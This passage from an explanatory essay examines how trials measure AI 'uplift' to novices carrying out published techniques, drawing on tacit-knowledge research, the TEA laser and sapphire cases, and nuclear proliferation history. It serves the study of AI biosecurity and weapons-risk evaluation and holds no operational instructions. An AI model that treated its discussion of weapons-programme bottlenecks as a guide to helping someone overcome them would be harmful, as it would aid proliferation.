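# How coding assistants help novices carry out long-published techniques, and how the effect is measured

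## Uplift, published techniques and tacit knowledge

A method can be in print for decades and still be too hard for almost everyone who reads about it. Instructions for grinding a telescope mirror by hand have been published since the nineteenth century, but a reader with no teacher and no practice will usually get a blurred image from a first attempt. The same is true of techniques that governments want to keep from spreading. Carrigan (2007) points out in *Learning to build the bomb* that most of the written knowledge behind nuclear weapons is available. The states that built them still sent scientists abroad to train in working laboratories.

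A published technique here is a method whose description has long been publicly available, whether or not a reader could carry it out. Execution means turning that description into a working result. AI models now answer technical questions, write programs and find faults in them, and researchers call the resulting improvement in what people can do "uplift".

One explanation of uplift is that AI mainly helps people carry out published techniques. Another is that it mainly supplies methods or facts that nobody had published. If the first is right, AI can increase the number of people able to use a dangerous technique without any scientific advance, and a safety policy that only checks whether a model reveals unpublished information gives little protection.

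### What the two accounts predict

If the execution account is right, novices (people without training in the task) should gain most, because AI substitutes for the skill they lack. Experts should gain little on techniques they have already mastered. The gains should appear on tasks with a known solution, especially where the written description is scattered or assumes training the reader does not have.

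If coding assistants help by supplying new knowledge, gains should appear on tasks that the published literature doesn't cover. Experts should gain too, and may gain more than novices, because they can recognise that a new method is sound and use it. A novice who receives an unpublished idea still has to carry it out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on computer-based biology problems, comes close to stating the execution account. It describes expertise as a natural barrier to hazardous experiments that people can now hand over to a general-purpose model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) is more cautious about who benefits. It argues that lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, while their limited expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Organised groups can pool skills and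 equipment to turn better information into capacity. States gain least relative to their existing capabilities, but even a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced laboratories support it.

Both sets of predictions are hard to test by looking only at who improved. Experts who already do a task almost perfectly have little room to improve, so a flat result for them may reflect the limits of the test rather than the effect of AI. A novice who succeeds with a model's advice usually cannot tell whether the advice came from an old manual or had never been published.

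### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than comparable people do with the tools they would otherwise have. A model's own test score therefore doesn't measure uplift, and neither does its users' success rate alone. The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* gives the harmless example of timing someone who uses the latest AI to do a programming job, such as writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, that might have taken an unaided person 80 hours in 2022. The weak point of this design is that the 80 hours are an estimate rather than a time measured in a real comparison group.

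In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to a group with AI or a control group without it, so that skill and motivation should on average be equal in both. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies. They treat uplift as a change in human performance compared with what would have happened without the AI, but call the term a misnomer because some trials find that AI does not help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect" for the same reason. It also reports that leading organisations use "uplift" in conflicting ways: for any gain in human performance, for gains by people who mean harm, or, in OpenAI's case, for the improvement of one model over an earlier one.

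The usual control group has the internet but no AI. People could search for techniques long before chatbots existed, so if the control group had no internet, the measured effect of AI would include help that a search engine already provides. Because both groups can find published techniques online, a difference between them has to come from something beyond the availability of the description, such as finding it faster, understanding it better or getting help when an attempt fails. An unpublished fact from the model could also produce a difference, so this comparison rules out some causes but doesn't identify the actual one.

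Several early studies of chemical and biological risk followed this pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams worked either with a model and the web or with the web alone. The exercise found no significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI's trial of the same year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild uplift. Both studies tested models that are now far behind the best, so they are now useful mainly for their design.

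A control group without AI is getting harder to assemble. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, notes that some researchers define the control condition as online resources equivalent to those of 2023, because search engines now include AI and much new online text comes from it. Control participants can also use AI in secret, which shrinks the measured uplift. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that patients in a medical trial's control group, by contrast, can rarely get the trial drug on their own. Uplift can also look larger than it is if control participants become discouraged when they learn that the other group has AI, or if the AI group receives training along with the model.

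The comparison group also determines what the trial measures. If the control group uses the internet as it was in 2023, the trial measures what AI as a whole has added. A company deciding whether to release a new model often needs to know what that model adds for someone who already has an older one, which this comparison cannot show.

### Three ways to state one result

Suppose 200 novices try to write a program that makes a telescope follow a star. Of the 100 with AI, 40 succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 in the control group. Researchers might report any of three figures for this result.

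| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio: one success rate divided by the other | 40% ÷ 20% | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio: one group's odds of success divided by the other's | (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 2.67 |
| Percentage-point difference | 40 − 20 | 20 points |

"Risk" here is the medical term for the probability of the outcome. If *p*₁ is the success rate with AI and *p*₀ is the rate in the control group, the odds ratio equals the risk ratio multiplied by (1 − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *p*₁), which in the example is 2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 2.67. Whenever AI helps, that multiplier exceeds 1, so the odds ratio exceeds the risk ratio. Cochrane, the organisation behind many systematic reviews in medicine, warns that readers often mistake the odds ratio for the risk ratio and so overestimate the effect, especially when success is common. In the example, they would conclude that AI made success 2.67 times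 as likely, when it made success twice as likely.

The ratios also have limits, so the raw counts are more informative than any single ratio. If two thirds of the control group succeed, the risk ratio cannot go above 1.5, however good the AI. If only 1 in 100 succeeds without AI and 2 in 100 with it, the risk ratio is again 2, but the difference is one percentage point. If nobody in the control group succeeds, as can happen with a hard technique, neither ratio can be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Statisticians then usually add one half to every count. With 5 successes in 100 against none in 100, that gives a risk ratio of 11, which depends heavily on the added halves.

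Researchers disagree about how far to pursue such figures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting effect sizes with margins of error and using a strict threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims. It also recommends that each finding specify the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after a test run with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing does not suit uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do. Some of each approach is needed, because researchers cannot show that AI caused the success without random assignment, and a success rate alone does not show what kind of help led to it.

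### Knowledge that documents leave out

Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents. Tacit knowledge is know-how that has not been, and perhaps cannot be, written down. Carrigan takes both definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave cycling and swimming as his first examples. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts. She relies on them while attending to the ride, and may not know what they are or may be wrong about them. If she turned her full attention to each movement, her performance would break down. Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. People recognise a face at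 a glance but cannot say which features they recognise it by. A medical student who has learnt the symptoms from a textbook still has to learn at the bedside how a disease looks.

Polanyi's answer to the objection that teachers do pass on skills matters for any set of instructions. He argued that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry the instructions out, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not put into words. He accepted that close study can put some parts of a skill into words, but the learner must still discover how to combine them.

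Polanyi's notion covers a great deal at once. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided it into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. The author of a guide to telescope mirrors may never mention that the glass has to cool before a test, because every mirror-maker the author knows waits without thinking about it.
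- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding a bicycle through city traffic depends on it, because the rider has to read what other road users expect.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins says that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It stays tacit because someone keeps it secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear ("mismatched saliences"). Much of what the laser builders in his early fieldwork had to learn from one another was relational. He holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that no method now in sight could do this for collective knowledge. The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner.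 In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the baking, but judging which loaves are good enough to sell depends on what a community of bread-eaters accepts.

These categories are less distinct than a list suggests. Relational knowledge is tacit only relative to particular people and circumstances, because a trick that one person leaves unspoken may be written in another's manual. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that relational knowledge exposes an ambiguity in the contrast between tacit and explicit.

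### What a text-based assistant could supply

Relational knowledge is the kind that an assistant is most likely to help with. Unlike a book, an assistant can respond to a novice's description of what went wrong, and the missing fact may be in a forum post or manual that the novice would never have found. The assistant can supply that fact only if someone wrote it down or the model can infer it from other text. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, stress that experts at the frontier of a science settle much of what they know in conversation within closed groups, while language models learn from text. But they also describe how some of that talk reaches print as a field matures. Long-published techniques should therefore suit assistants well, because people have had decades to write down the tricks, except where secrecy prevented it. However, the source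 of a model's text does not determine how much the model can infer from it.

Words can shorten the practice that somatic knowledge requires, but cannot replace it. An assistant with video might watch a user's hands and correct their movements, much as a coach does. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tried an assistant that worked with video, voice and text, and reports trouble with its interfaces.

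Collective knowledge is the most disputed kind of tacit knowledge. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, allows that language models may keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet, but notes that they produce fabrications as fluently as facts. This hurts novices most, since they lack the judgement to tell a sound answer from a false one. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that such models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the internal structures that cause and explain behaviour. Even if she is right, a model may be unable to pass such knowledge on to its user.

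Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their argument that what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate capabilities, and that a model can put guidance for them into words. This is persuasive for relational knowledge but less so for manual skill, because a learner who has guidance in words must still cross Polanyi's gap. Only a trial with people can measure how wide that gap is for a given task.

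### The barriers between a description and a result

"Execution" covers several different obstacles, and AI does not lower them equally. The amateur's telescope shows them separately.

| Barrier | For the telescope | What an assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the description | Picking a sound design out of many books and web pages | Search, compare and recommend |
| Understanding it | Following the optics and the vocabulary | Explain, and answer further questions |
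| Writing the code | Programming the motors that follow a star | Write the program, and in some cases run and repair it |
| Manual skill | Grinding and polishing the glass | Describe the motions and diagnose faults; the hands still need practice |
| Materials | Getting glass, abrasives and motors | Draw up a list; the money and the buying stay with the person |
| Organisation | Keeping a club at work on the parts for a year | Draft plans; trust and cooperation stay with people |

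*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* divides the work differently and recommends measuring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. Troubleshooting and recovery have no rows of their own in the table because they recur at every barrier, whenever an attempt fails.

A novice has to pass every barrier in a task to finish it, so a trial that counts only finished telescopes could easily miss a large effect on one step. Suppose 20% of novices can write the code, 10% have the manual skill, and the two are independent. Then 2% finish. If AI raises the share who can write the code to 80% and doesn't change manual skill, 8% finish. The risk ratio is 4 for both the coding step and the finished telescope, but the difference is 60 percentage points for the coding step and only 6 for the telescope. A trial with 100 people in each group would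 yield about 8 finished telescopes with AI and 2 without. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that measuring the steps of a long task separately preserves information about such effects.

### Chatbots and coding agents

A chatbot is an AI model that answers in conversation and leaves the user to carry out its suggestions. A novice who asks one for a program has to copy the code, run it, notice any error, describe it to the chatbot and try the next suggestion. Someone who doesn't know how to run a program, or which part of an error message matters, can get stuck even when the code is nearly correct. A coding agent writes the code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again by itself. The term "coding assistant" covers chatbots, coding agents and tools in between.

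Much practical knowledge of programming lies in trying code and fixing what fails, and the agent does this for the user. It may never explain this knowledge to the user, but that doesn't affect the result. Whether an assistant can tell a novice what an expert knows is the central question for a chatbot, but it matters much less when the assistant can act on that knowledge. This applies only to work done on a computer. A coding agent can write the program for the telescope's motors and test it in simulation, but it cannot polish the mirror.

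In a study, chatbots and agents amount to different treatments. With a chatbot, the outcome depends heavily on how well people ask questions and judge the answers. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of getting used to it. An agent leaves less for the user to do, so a trial of one comes closer to measuring what the AI can do alone. The tool can also change during a study. Another expert, working on a cybersecurity study, had planned around public models that could run code and install software, then saw what was nominally the same model refuse more and more requests after an update.

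## The TEA laser: a published design that could not be built from paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a kind of gas laser that nobody else had managed to build. British physicists soon tried to copy it, and Collins, then a master's student, visited their laboratories to find out how they learned to build it. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had built the laser from written sources alone. His study is an early example of the comparison made in today's uplift trials, between people who had only the documents and people who also had help.

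### The laser and the laboratories

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". Physicists wanted to run carbon dioxide lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at those pressures the electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadian design solved this problem. It first worked in early 1968 and stayed classified for two years.

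The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for items any laser laboratory would already own. Someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Lack of money or staff therefore can't easily explain why trained physicists failed.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built the laser or were trying to. He found them by asking at each one who else was working on it. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. He found three laboratories through the questionnaire, four through the grant applications and one through the citations, all already on his list. He interviewed the scientists at length and toured their laboratories, and later did the same at the five North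 American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

*Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), an interview, revisits the method. As in earlier studies of scientific communication, Collins asked people what they read and whom they spoke to, but he also compared those whose laser worked with those whose device looked like a laser but did not work. He returned to the subject in a short paper with R. Harrison, *Building a TEA Laser* (1975), and in the book *Changing Order* (1985, second edition 1992).

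### From failed copies to tacit knowledge

Collins begins his argument by noting that several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources and none had succeeded. Most British scientists heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first journal article followed in June. By the time Collins published, there was a considerable literature, and some groups also had preprints and internal reports.

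Every laboratory in the study that learned to build a TEA laser, apart from the inventors', had been in contact with a laboratory where the laser already worked, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between the two. Collins mapped twelve of these links, four of which involved someone working at the source laboratory for a time. A single visit was often not enough, and groups that failed after one went back or telephoned. Two people described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both attempts failed, even though such a person could have passed on anything the builders had managed to put into words.

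The builders often could not say what made their lasers work. One told Collins he had four contradictory theories. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example he now uses most. The laser failed if the lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode was too long. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. People who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode, though many did not know why it mattered.

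Sometimes the documents implied that the laser needed more precision than it did. One source laboratory described the shape of its electrodes in equations and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly by hand, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

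Collins concluded that learning to build the laser was more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. He reached this view before he had heard of tacit knowledge, Polanyi's term, which a referee for the journal suggested to him. Collins told Fetz that the term has been a mixed blessing, because Polanyi meant personal understanding and Collins meant a way of life that people share.

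### Why a working laser is a good test

Collins told Jomisko (2013), in *Harry's Code*, that the TEA laser's beam was so powerful that it made concrete smoke. The builder could therefore not be mistaken about whether the laser worked, and nobody else had to rely on the builder's opinion.

Collins learned how much this mattered when he used the same method to study gravitational-wave detectors in 1972. Physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should register any waves, so neither he nor they could tell who had built one properly. He called this problem the "experimenters' regress", because people need to know the right result to judge the experiment, and need a working experiment to find the right result. A study of execution therefore needs a task where everyone agrees on what counts as success.

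Even the laser was an imperfect test of skill. One scientist told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, and unpredictably. A group that failed on a given day might still have had the skill, so a study that allows only one attempt would count some competent people as failures.

### Sapphire and trust in another group's result

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a second technique that was hard to copy. A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50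 million in sapphire.

Success was fairly easy to recognise here too. The experimenter hangs a crystal from a thread, sets it vibrating and times the decay. A clumsy set-up drains energy from the crystal and lowers the reading, while very few mistakes can raise it.

In 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They got no high reading in either place. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without a reading above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov, they measured more than 100 million, and then got a similar figure from a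 crystal grown in America. One of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov was already in print. Braginsky's book mentions that a film of fat between thread and crystal is important, but it could not convey how much fat to use. One experimenter told Collins that he judged the amount by eye. The book also has a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the length for a drawing convention. The Glasgow group had used much longer threads until they saw Checkhov's.

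The Glasgow group said that the main thing they learned was patience. They would once have accepted a reading that stayed the same through a morning's runs, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes to the set-up. Scientists usually come to trust a result after someone repeats it, but Collins argues that the Glasgow group managed to repeat this one because they already trusted it enough to keep going. He compares a sceptical group to someone who thinks that cycling takes a minute to learn, falls off for a few minutes and decides that bicycles cannot be ridden.

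As a remedy, he proposes that scientists document how many months and attempts their first success took, and how many a new measurement still takes, so that readers know how long to persist.

### What else contact may have brought

Collins did not randomly assign laboratories to have contact, so something else that came with the contact could explain the successes. One possibility is parts, since Checkhov brought sapphire and fine silk thread as well as advice. The reading from the American crystal shows that the Russian sapphire was not essential, and an Australian group reported a replication in July 1999 using tungsten wire instead of silk. But for the Glasgow group, nobody can separate the effect of the thread from that of the advice.

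Confidence is harder to rule out, because Collins counts it among the things people gain through personal contact. If belief in the result keeps people working until they succeed, their success does not prove that the documents lacked technical information. The Glasgow group's failures between the two visits are only weak evidence that confidence was not enough, because the group spent three weeks of that time on a poor crystal.

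The laboratories with contacts may also have been better ones. Nearly every laboratory told Collins that it preferred to share information with those who had something to offer in return, and six of the twelve links came from earlier exchanges. A group that got stuck could also telephone another laboratory. It then no longer counted as working from documents alone, even if it would have succeeded that way after another year.

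*The TEA Set*, published in 1974, suggests that some of the failures came from facts the inventors chose to leave out. It describes the early articles as little more than claims to priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Another scientist admitted that he answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not tell them everything. In 2021, Collins recalled instead that the journals had carried "very good information" about how to build the laser, but the 1974 account is closer to the events. Deliberate omission cannot explain the lead or the banister rail, because there the builders themselves did not know what mattered.

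The sample was small, and Collins called it probably "untypically suitable" for his thesis. The field was so new that few scientists had learned the relevant skills in their training, and such skills are easier to see in experimental work. The evidence about learning from a go-between is suggestive but limited to two failed attempts.

Other scholars have questioned the claims Collins based on this evidence. Pinch (2013) asks whether some of Collins's examples support the conclusions he draws from them. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, argues that Collins mistakes evidence of social interaction for evidence that groups hold collective knowledge. Turner's objection does not affect the practical finding that people with access to the skill succeeded more often, whether it belonged to a community or to individuals who talked to each other.

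*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique, objects to the example of the lead. If nobody knew that the lead's length mattered, then nobody had tacit knowledge of it, and people just happened to copy the short lead. This is a good objection to the word "knowledge". It also suggests that a photograph or a scale drawing might have shown the short lead to someone who hadn't travelled to see the laser, though the diagram in Braginsky's book shows that readers can miss such a feature even when they look at it.

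### Unwritten, or not written yet

The most serious challenge to Collins is that the missing know-how may not have been written down yet. He can now explain the problem with the lead in two sentences of a magazine interview. As early as 1974, he noted that an American university laboratory was trying to build the laser from a new article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. But the laboratory first telephoned the authors, and it changed its plans because of the call. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would end.

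He concedes much of this, since he also calls know-how tacit when nobody has written it down yet. He describes how difficult procedures become routine: contact between scientists reveals hidden details, scientists come to understand why a step works, the skill spreads from person to person, or someone builds the whole procedure into a machine. But he replies that science keeps producing new experiments, and each goes through a period when part of the skill passes only between people. He adds that even a full set of instructions depends on abilities, such as using language, that nobody can yet spell out.

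Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, go further and say that people can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. The laser case does not support so strong a claim, since a reader today can learn about the lead from print. Practitioners' claims that their craft cannot be written down also call for caution. Lynch points out that people have used the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour disputes and to protect the independence of their professions.

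To decide whether an AI assistant helped with execution or supplied new knowledge, researchers have to check what had been published by the date of the trial. The importance of the lead had not been published in 1971, so an assistant that worked it out then would have supplied new knowledge, even if its user only wanted to carry out a published design. An assistant that gives the same advice today is helping someone use what is already in print.

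### Success from documents alone and success with help

Collins's comparison can be turned into a measurement, but not with his own figures. He reports that several groups failed using documents alone but doesn't say how many tried, so their success rate can't be compared with that of groups that had help.

A trial could compare an AI assistant with in-person help by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group would get only the documents, the second would also get a visit from an experienced builder, and the third would get the documents and an AI assistant. Suppose that 5% succeed with the documents alone, 65% with the visitor and 35% with the assistant. The visitor would then add 60 percentage points and the assistant 30, so the assistant would provide half the benefit of learning from someone who can do it.

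A fourth group could receive the documents, the parts and an assurance that the technique works, but no advice. Its results would show how much of the gap comes from materials and confidence. The researchers would also have to stop the documents-only group from calling an expert, allow everyone enough time for repeated failures, and record how many hours each person spent. Without that record, they could attribute gains to better advice when they came from spending more time.

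## Nuclear and biological weapons programmes: what documents did not convey

A TEA laser cost a laboratory at most £2,000, whereas a state that wants a nuclear weapon can spend billions, employ thousands of people and steal the drawings. In a 1995 article, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, asked whether tacit knowledge still matters at that scale. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

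### The argument that the bomb could be forgotten

Many people hold that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because the knowledge of how to make them will always exist. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this was largely wrong. They argued in four steps:

1. Written knowledge survives once it has spread widely, but a skill decays when people stop practising it, and it dies with them if they teach nobody.
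2. Designing and making nuclear weapons takes skill of this kind as well as written knowledge.
3. If all such work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill could disappear.
4. People who started again from the surviving documents would have to recreate the skill, and there is no reason in principle to expect this to be easier than creating it the first time.

They concluded that a later generation would have to reinvent the weapons to some degree, not simply copy them. This can be checked now. If the argument is right, a state that gets documents from an earlier programme, but no experienced people, should still have to repeat much of the work, and its weapon may differ from the original.

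### What designers said they knew

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, began with most of the physics it needed. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join because he thought the design would be easy once the nuclear material was available. The first plan, drawn up in 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify one of the materials on site, but much came from engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

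This history shows that knowledge of nuclear physics was not enough, but it does not show that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the laboratory may only have lacked written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly American, provide more direct evidence on this point. The interviews covered how designers work and kept to unclassified matters.

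By then designers relied on computer programs of up to a million lines. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs only approximated reality, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive power counted as "pretty good". Designers had to judge which parts of a program to trust and whether a small change in a weapon mattered. One had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

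Designers held much of this judgement as a group. Senior designers taught junior ones by working beside them, and no design went into production until colleagues had reviewed it at length. Factory workers had their own know-how, having learned to fill gaps in the written specifications, so a weapon made years later by different people from the same documents might differ slightly.

A voluntary halt to US nuclear testing, which began in 1958 and lasted three years, gives limited evidence of what happens when practice stops. Older staff recalled that people increasingly believed their calculations, especially as some senior colleagues left. After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. This is better evidence for the value of tests than for the loss of skill, since even the most experienced designers would have had no test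 results to check their calculations against.

The designers also had a motive to stress judgement. Many opposed a permanent test ban, and the claim that computers could not replace experience helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computing specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that programs were enough. This is a fair reply, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, and a first, crude weapon may need much less judgement.

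### Programmes that started from someone else's design

The spread of nuclear weapons offers a test that does not rely on designers' accounts of themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the help each programme had received and the time it took.

| Programme | Design documents from an earlier programme | Staff who had worked on an earlier design | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | None | 1942–1945 |
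| Soviet Union | Detailed description from a spy | None | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | Manual compiled from memory | Members of the wartime mission to Los Alamos | 1947–1952 |
| France | None known | None | 1955–1960 |
| China | Little | None | About 1955–1964 |

The Soviet case comes closest to a direct test of the new-knowledge account. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet team therefore had unpublished facts when it set out to copy the bomb. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments. The project took slightly longer than the original.

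The description was still useful. Together with the official history that the American government published in 1945, it gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. Khariton also had reason to play down what his country owed to a spy. And much of the four years went into building an industry to produce the nuclear material, and no description of the bomb could have supplied that industry. Even with unpublished facts, the team still had to carry out the work, though no one knows how long the project would have taken without them.

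Britain's atomic programme grew far larger than planned, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which should have made the work easier. They wrote down what they remembered in the hope of avoiding "all the laborious Los Alamos work". In 1944, planners expected all atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, of whom over 1,000 worked on the weapon. The former Los Alamos staff could list the parts and explain the principle, but none of them had seen every side of the work, and knowing what a part should be like was not enough to make it.

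Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build its first atomic bomb, though it should have finished sooner if contact with experienced people were decisive. But Britain had less money, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff, while Stalin gave his project top priority. This difference in resources could easily hide any benefit from experience.

The British weapon ended up different from the American one because the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi attach some significance to the difference, but it is weak evidence that copying fails.

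When Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952, it had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but few people who had designed a weapon and poor relations with those who had. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the test tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are weak evidence of what a group can do with an existing design. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, including those by countries with no experienced designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view.

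Two later programmes had advantages that earlier ones lacked. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon that China had already tested. Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it, and one official compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Iraq had ample computing power, had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment abroad. Its programme had run since the mid-1970s, but when international inspectors examined it after the 1991 Gulf War, they found successively better designs and no final one. Their findings suggested a shortage of skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also set the programme back in 1981 by disabling Iraq's main reactor.

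Every national programme had to produce its own nuclear material as well as a design, so MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to draw any conclusion about how many months or years a design takes. They are right to be cautious, and the comparison shows only that documents did not reduce the task to copying. In three cases out of four, later states moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States had, which suggests to MacKenzie and Spinardi that tacit knowledge matters more for the first weapon than for the move to a hydrogen bomb.

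### Slower, but not impossible

MacKenzie and Spinardi list three reasons why reinvention might be easier than their argument implies. People would know that the task was possible, which the first designers did not. Some of the skills would survive in civil nuclear power and conventional military work. And all the programmes they studied had aimed at a reliable arsenal, whereas a group content with one crude weapon might need less. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that such a group could manage with ordinary tools if it had the nuclear material. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis, arguing that the group would need specialists in several fields and that even practised methods would go wrong when inexperienced people used them.

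In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. Their argument is therefore about how hard it would be to rebuild arsenals, and is much less reassuring about a single weapon. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons.

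In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, Dennis concludes from the same cases that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but that it causes more early failures, raises the cost and delays the result. He calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay is valuable to an intelligence service because it gives governments time to notice a programme and respond. Dennis doubts that Libya, which reportedly ordered a complete weapons complex from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, had anyone who could have run it.

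Dennis adds that what counts as tacit changes over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, early builders of particle accelerators often failed until they hired someone who had worked with the inventor, but companies can now buy an accelerator. A delay measured in the 1940s may therefore be a poor guide to the delay today, though Iraq's experience suggests that buying equipment shifts the need for skill more than it removes it.

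### Three physicists and the open literature

In May 1964, the American government's laboratory at Livermore began an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown number of countries that might follow the existing nuclear powers. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) described the laboratory's method, and the National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified documents with an account of the project.

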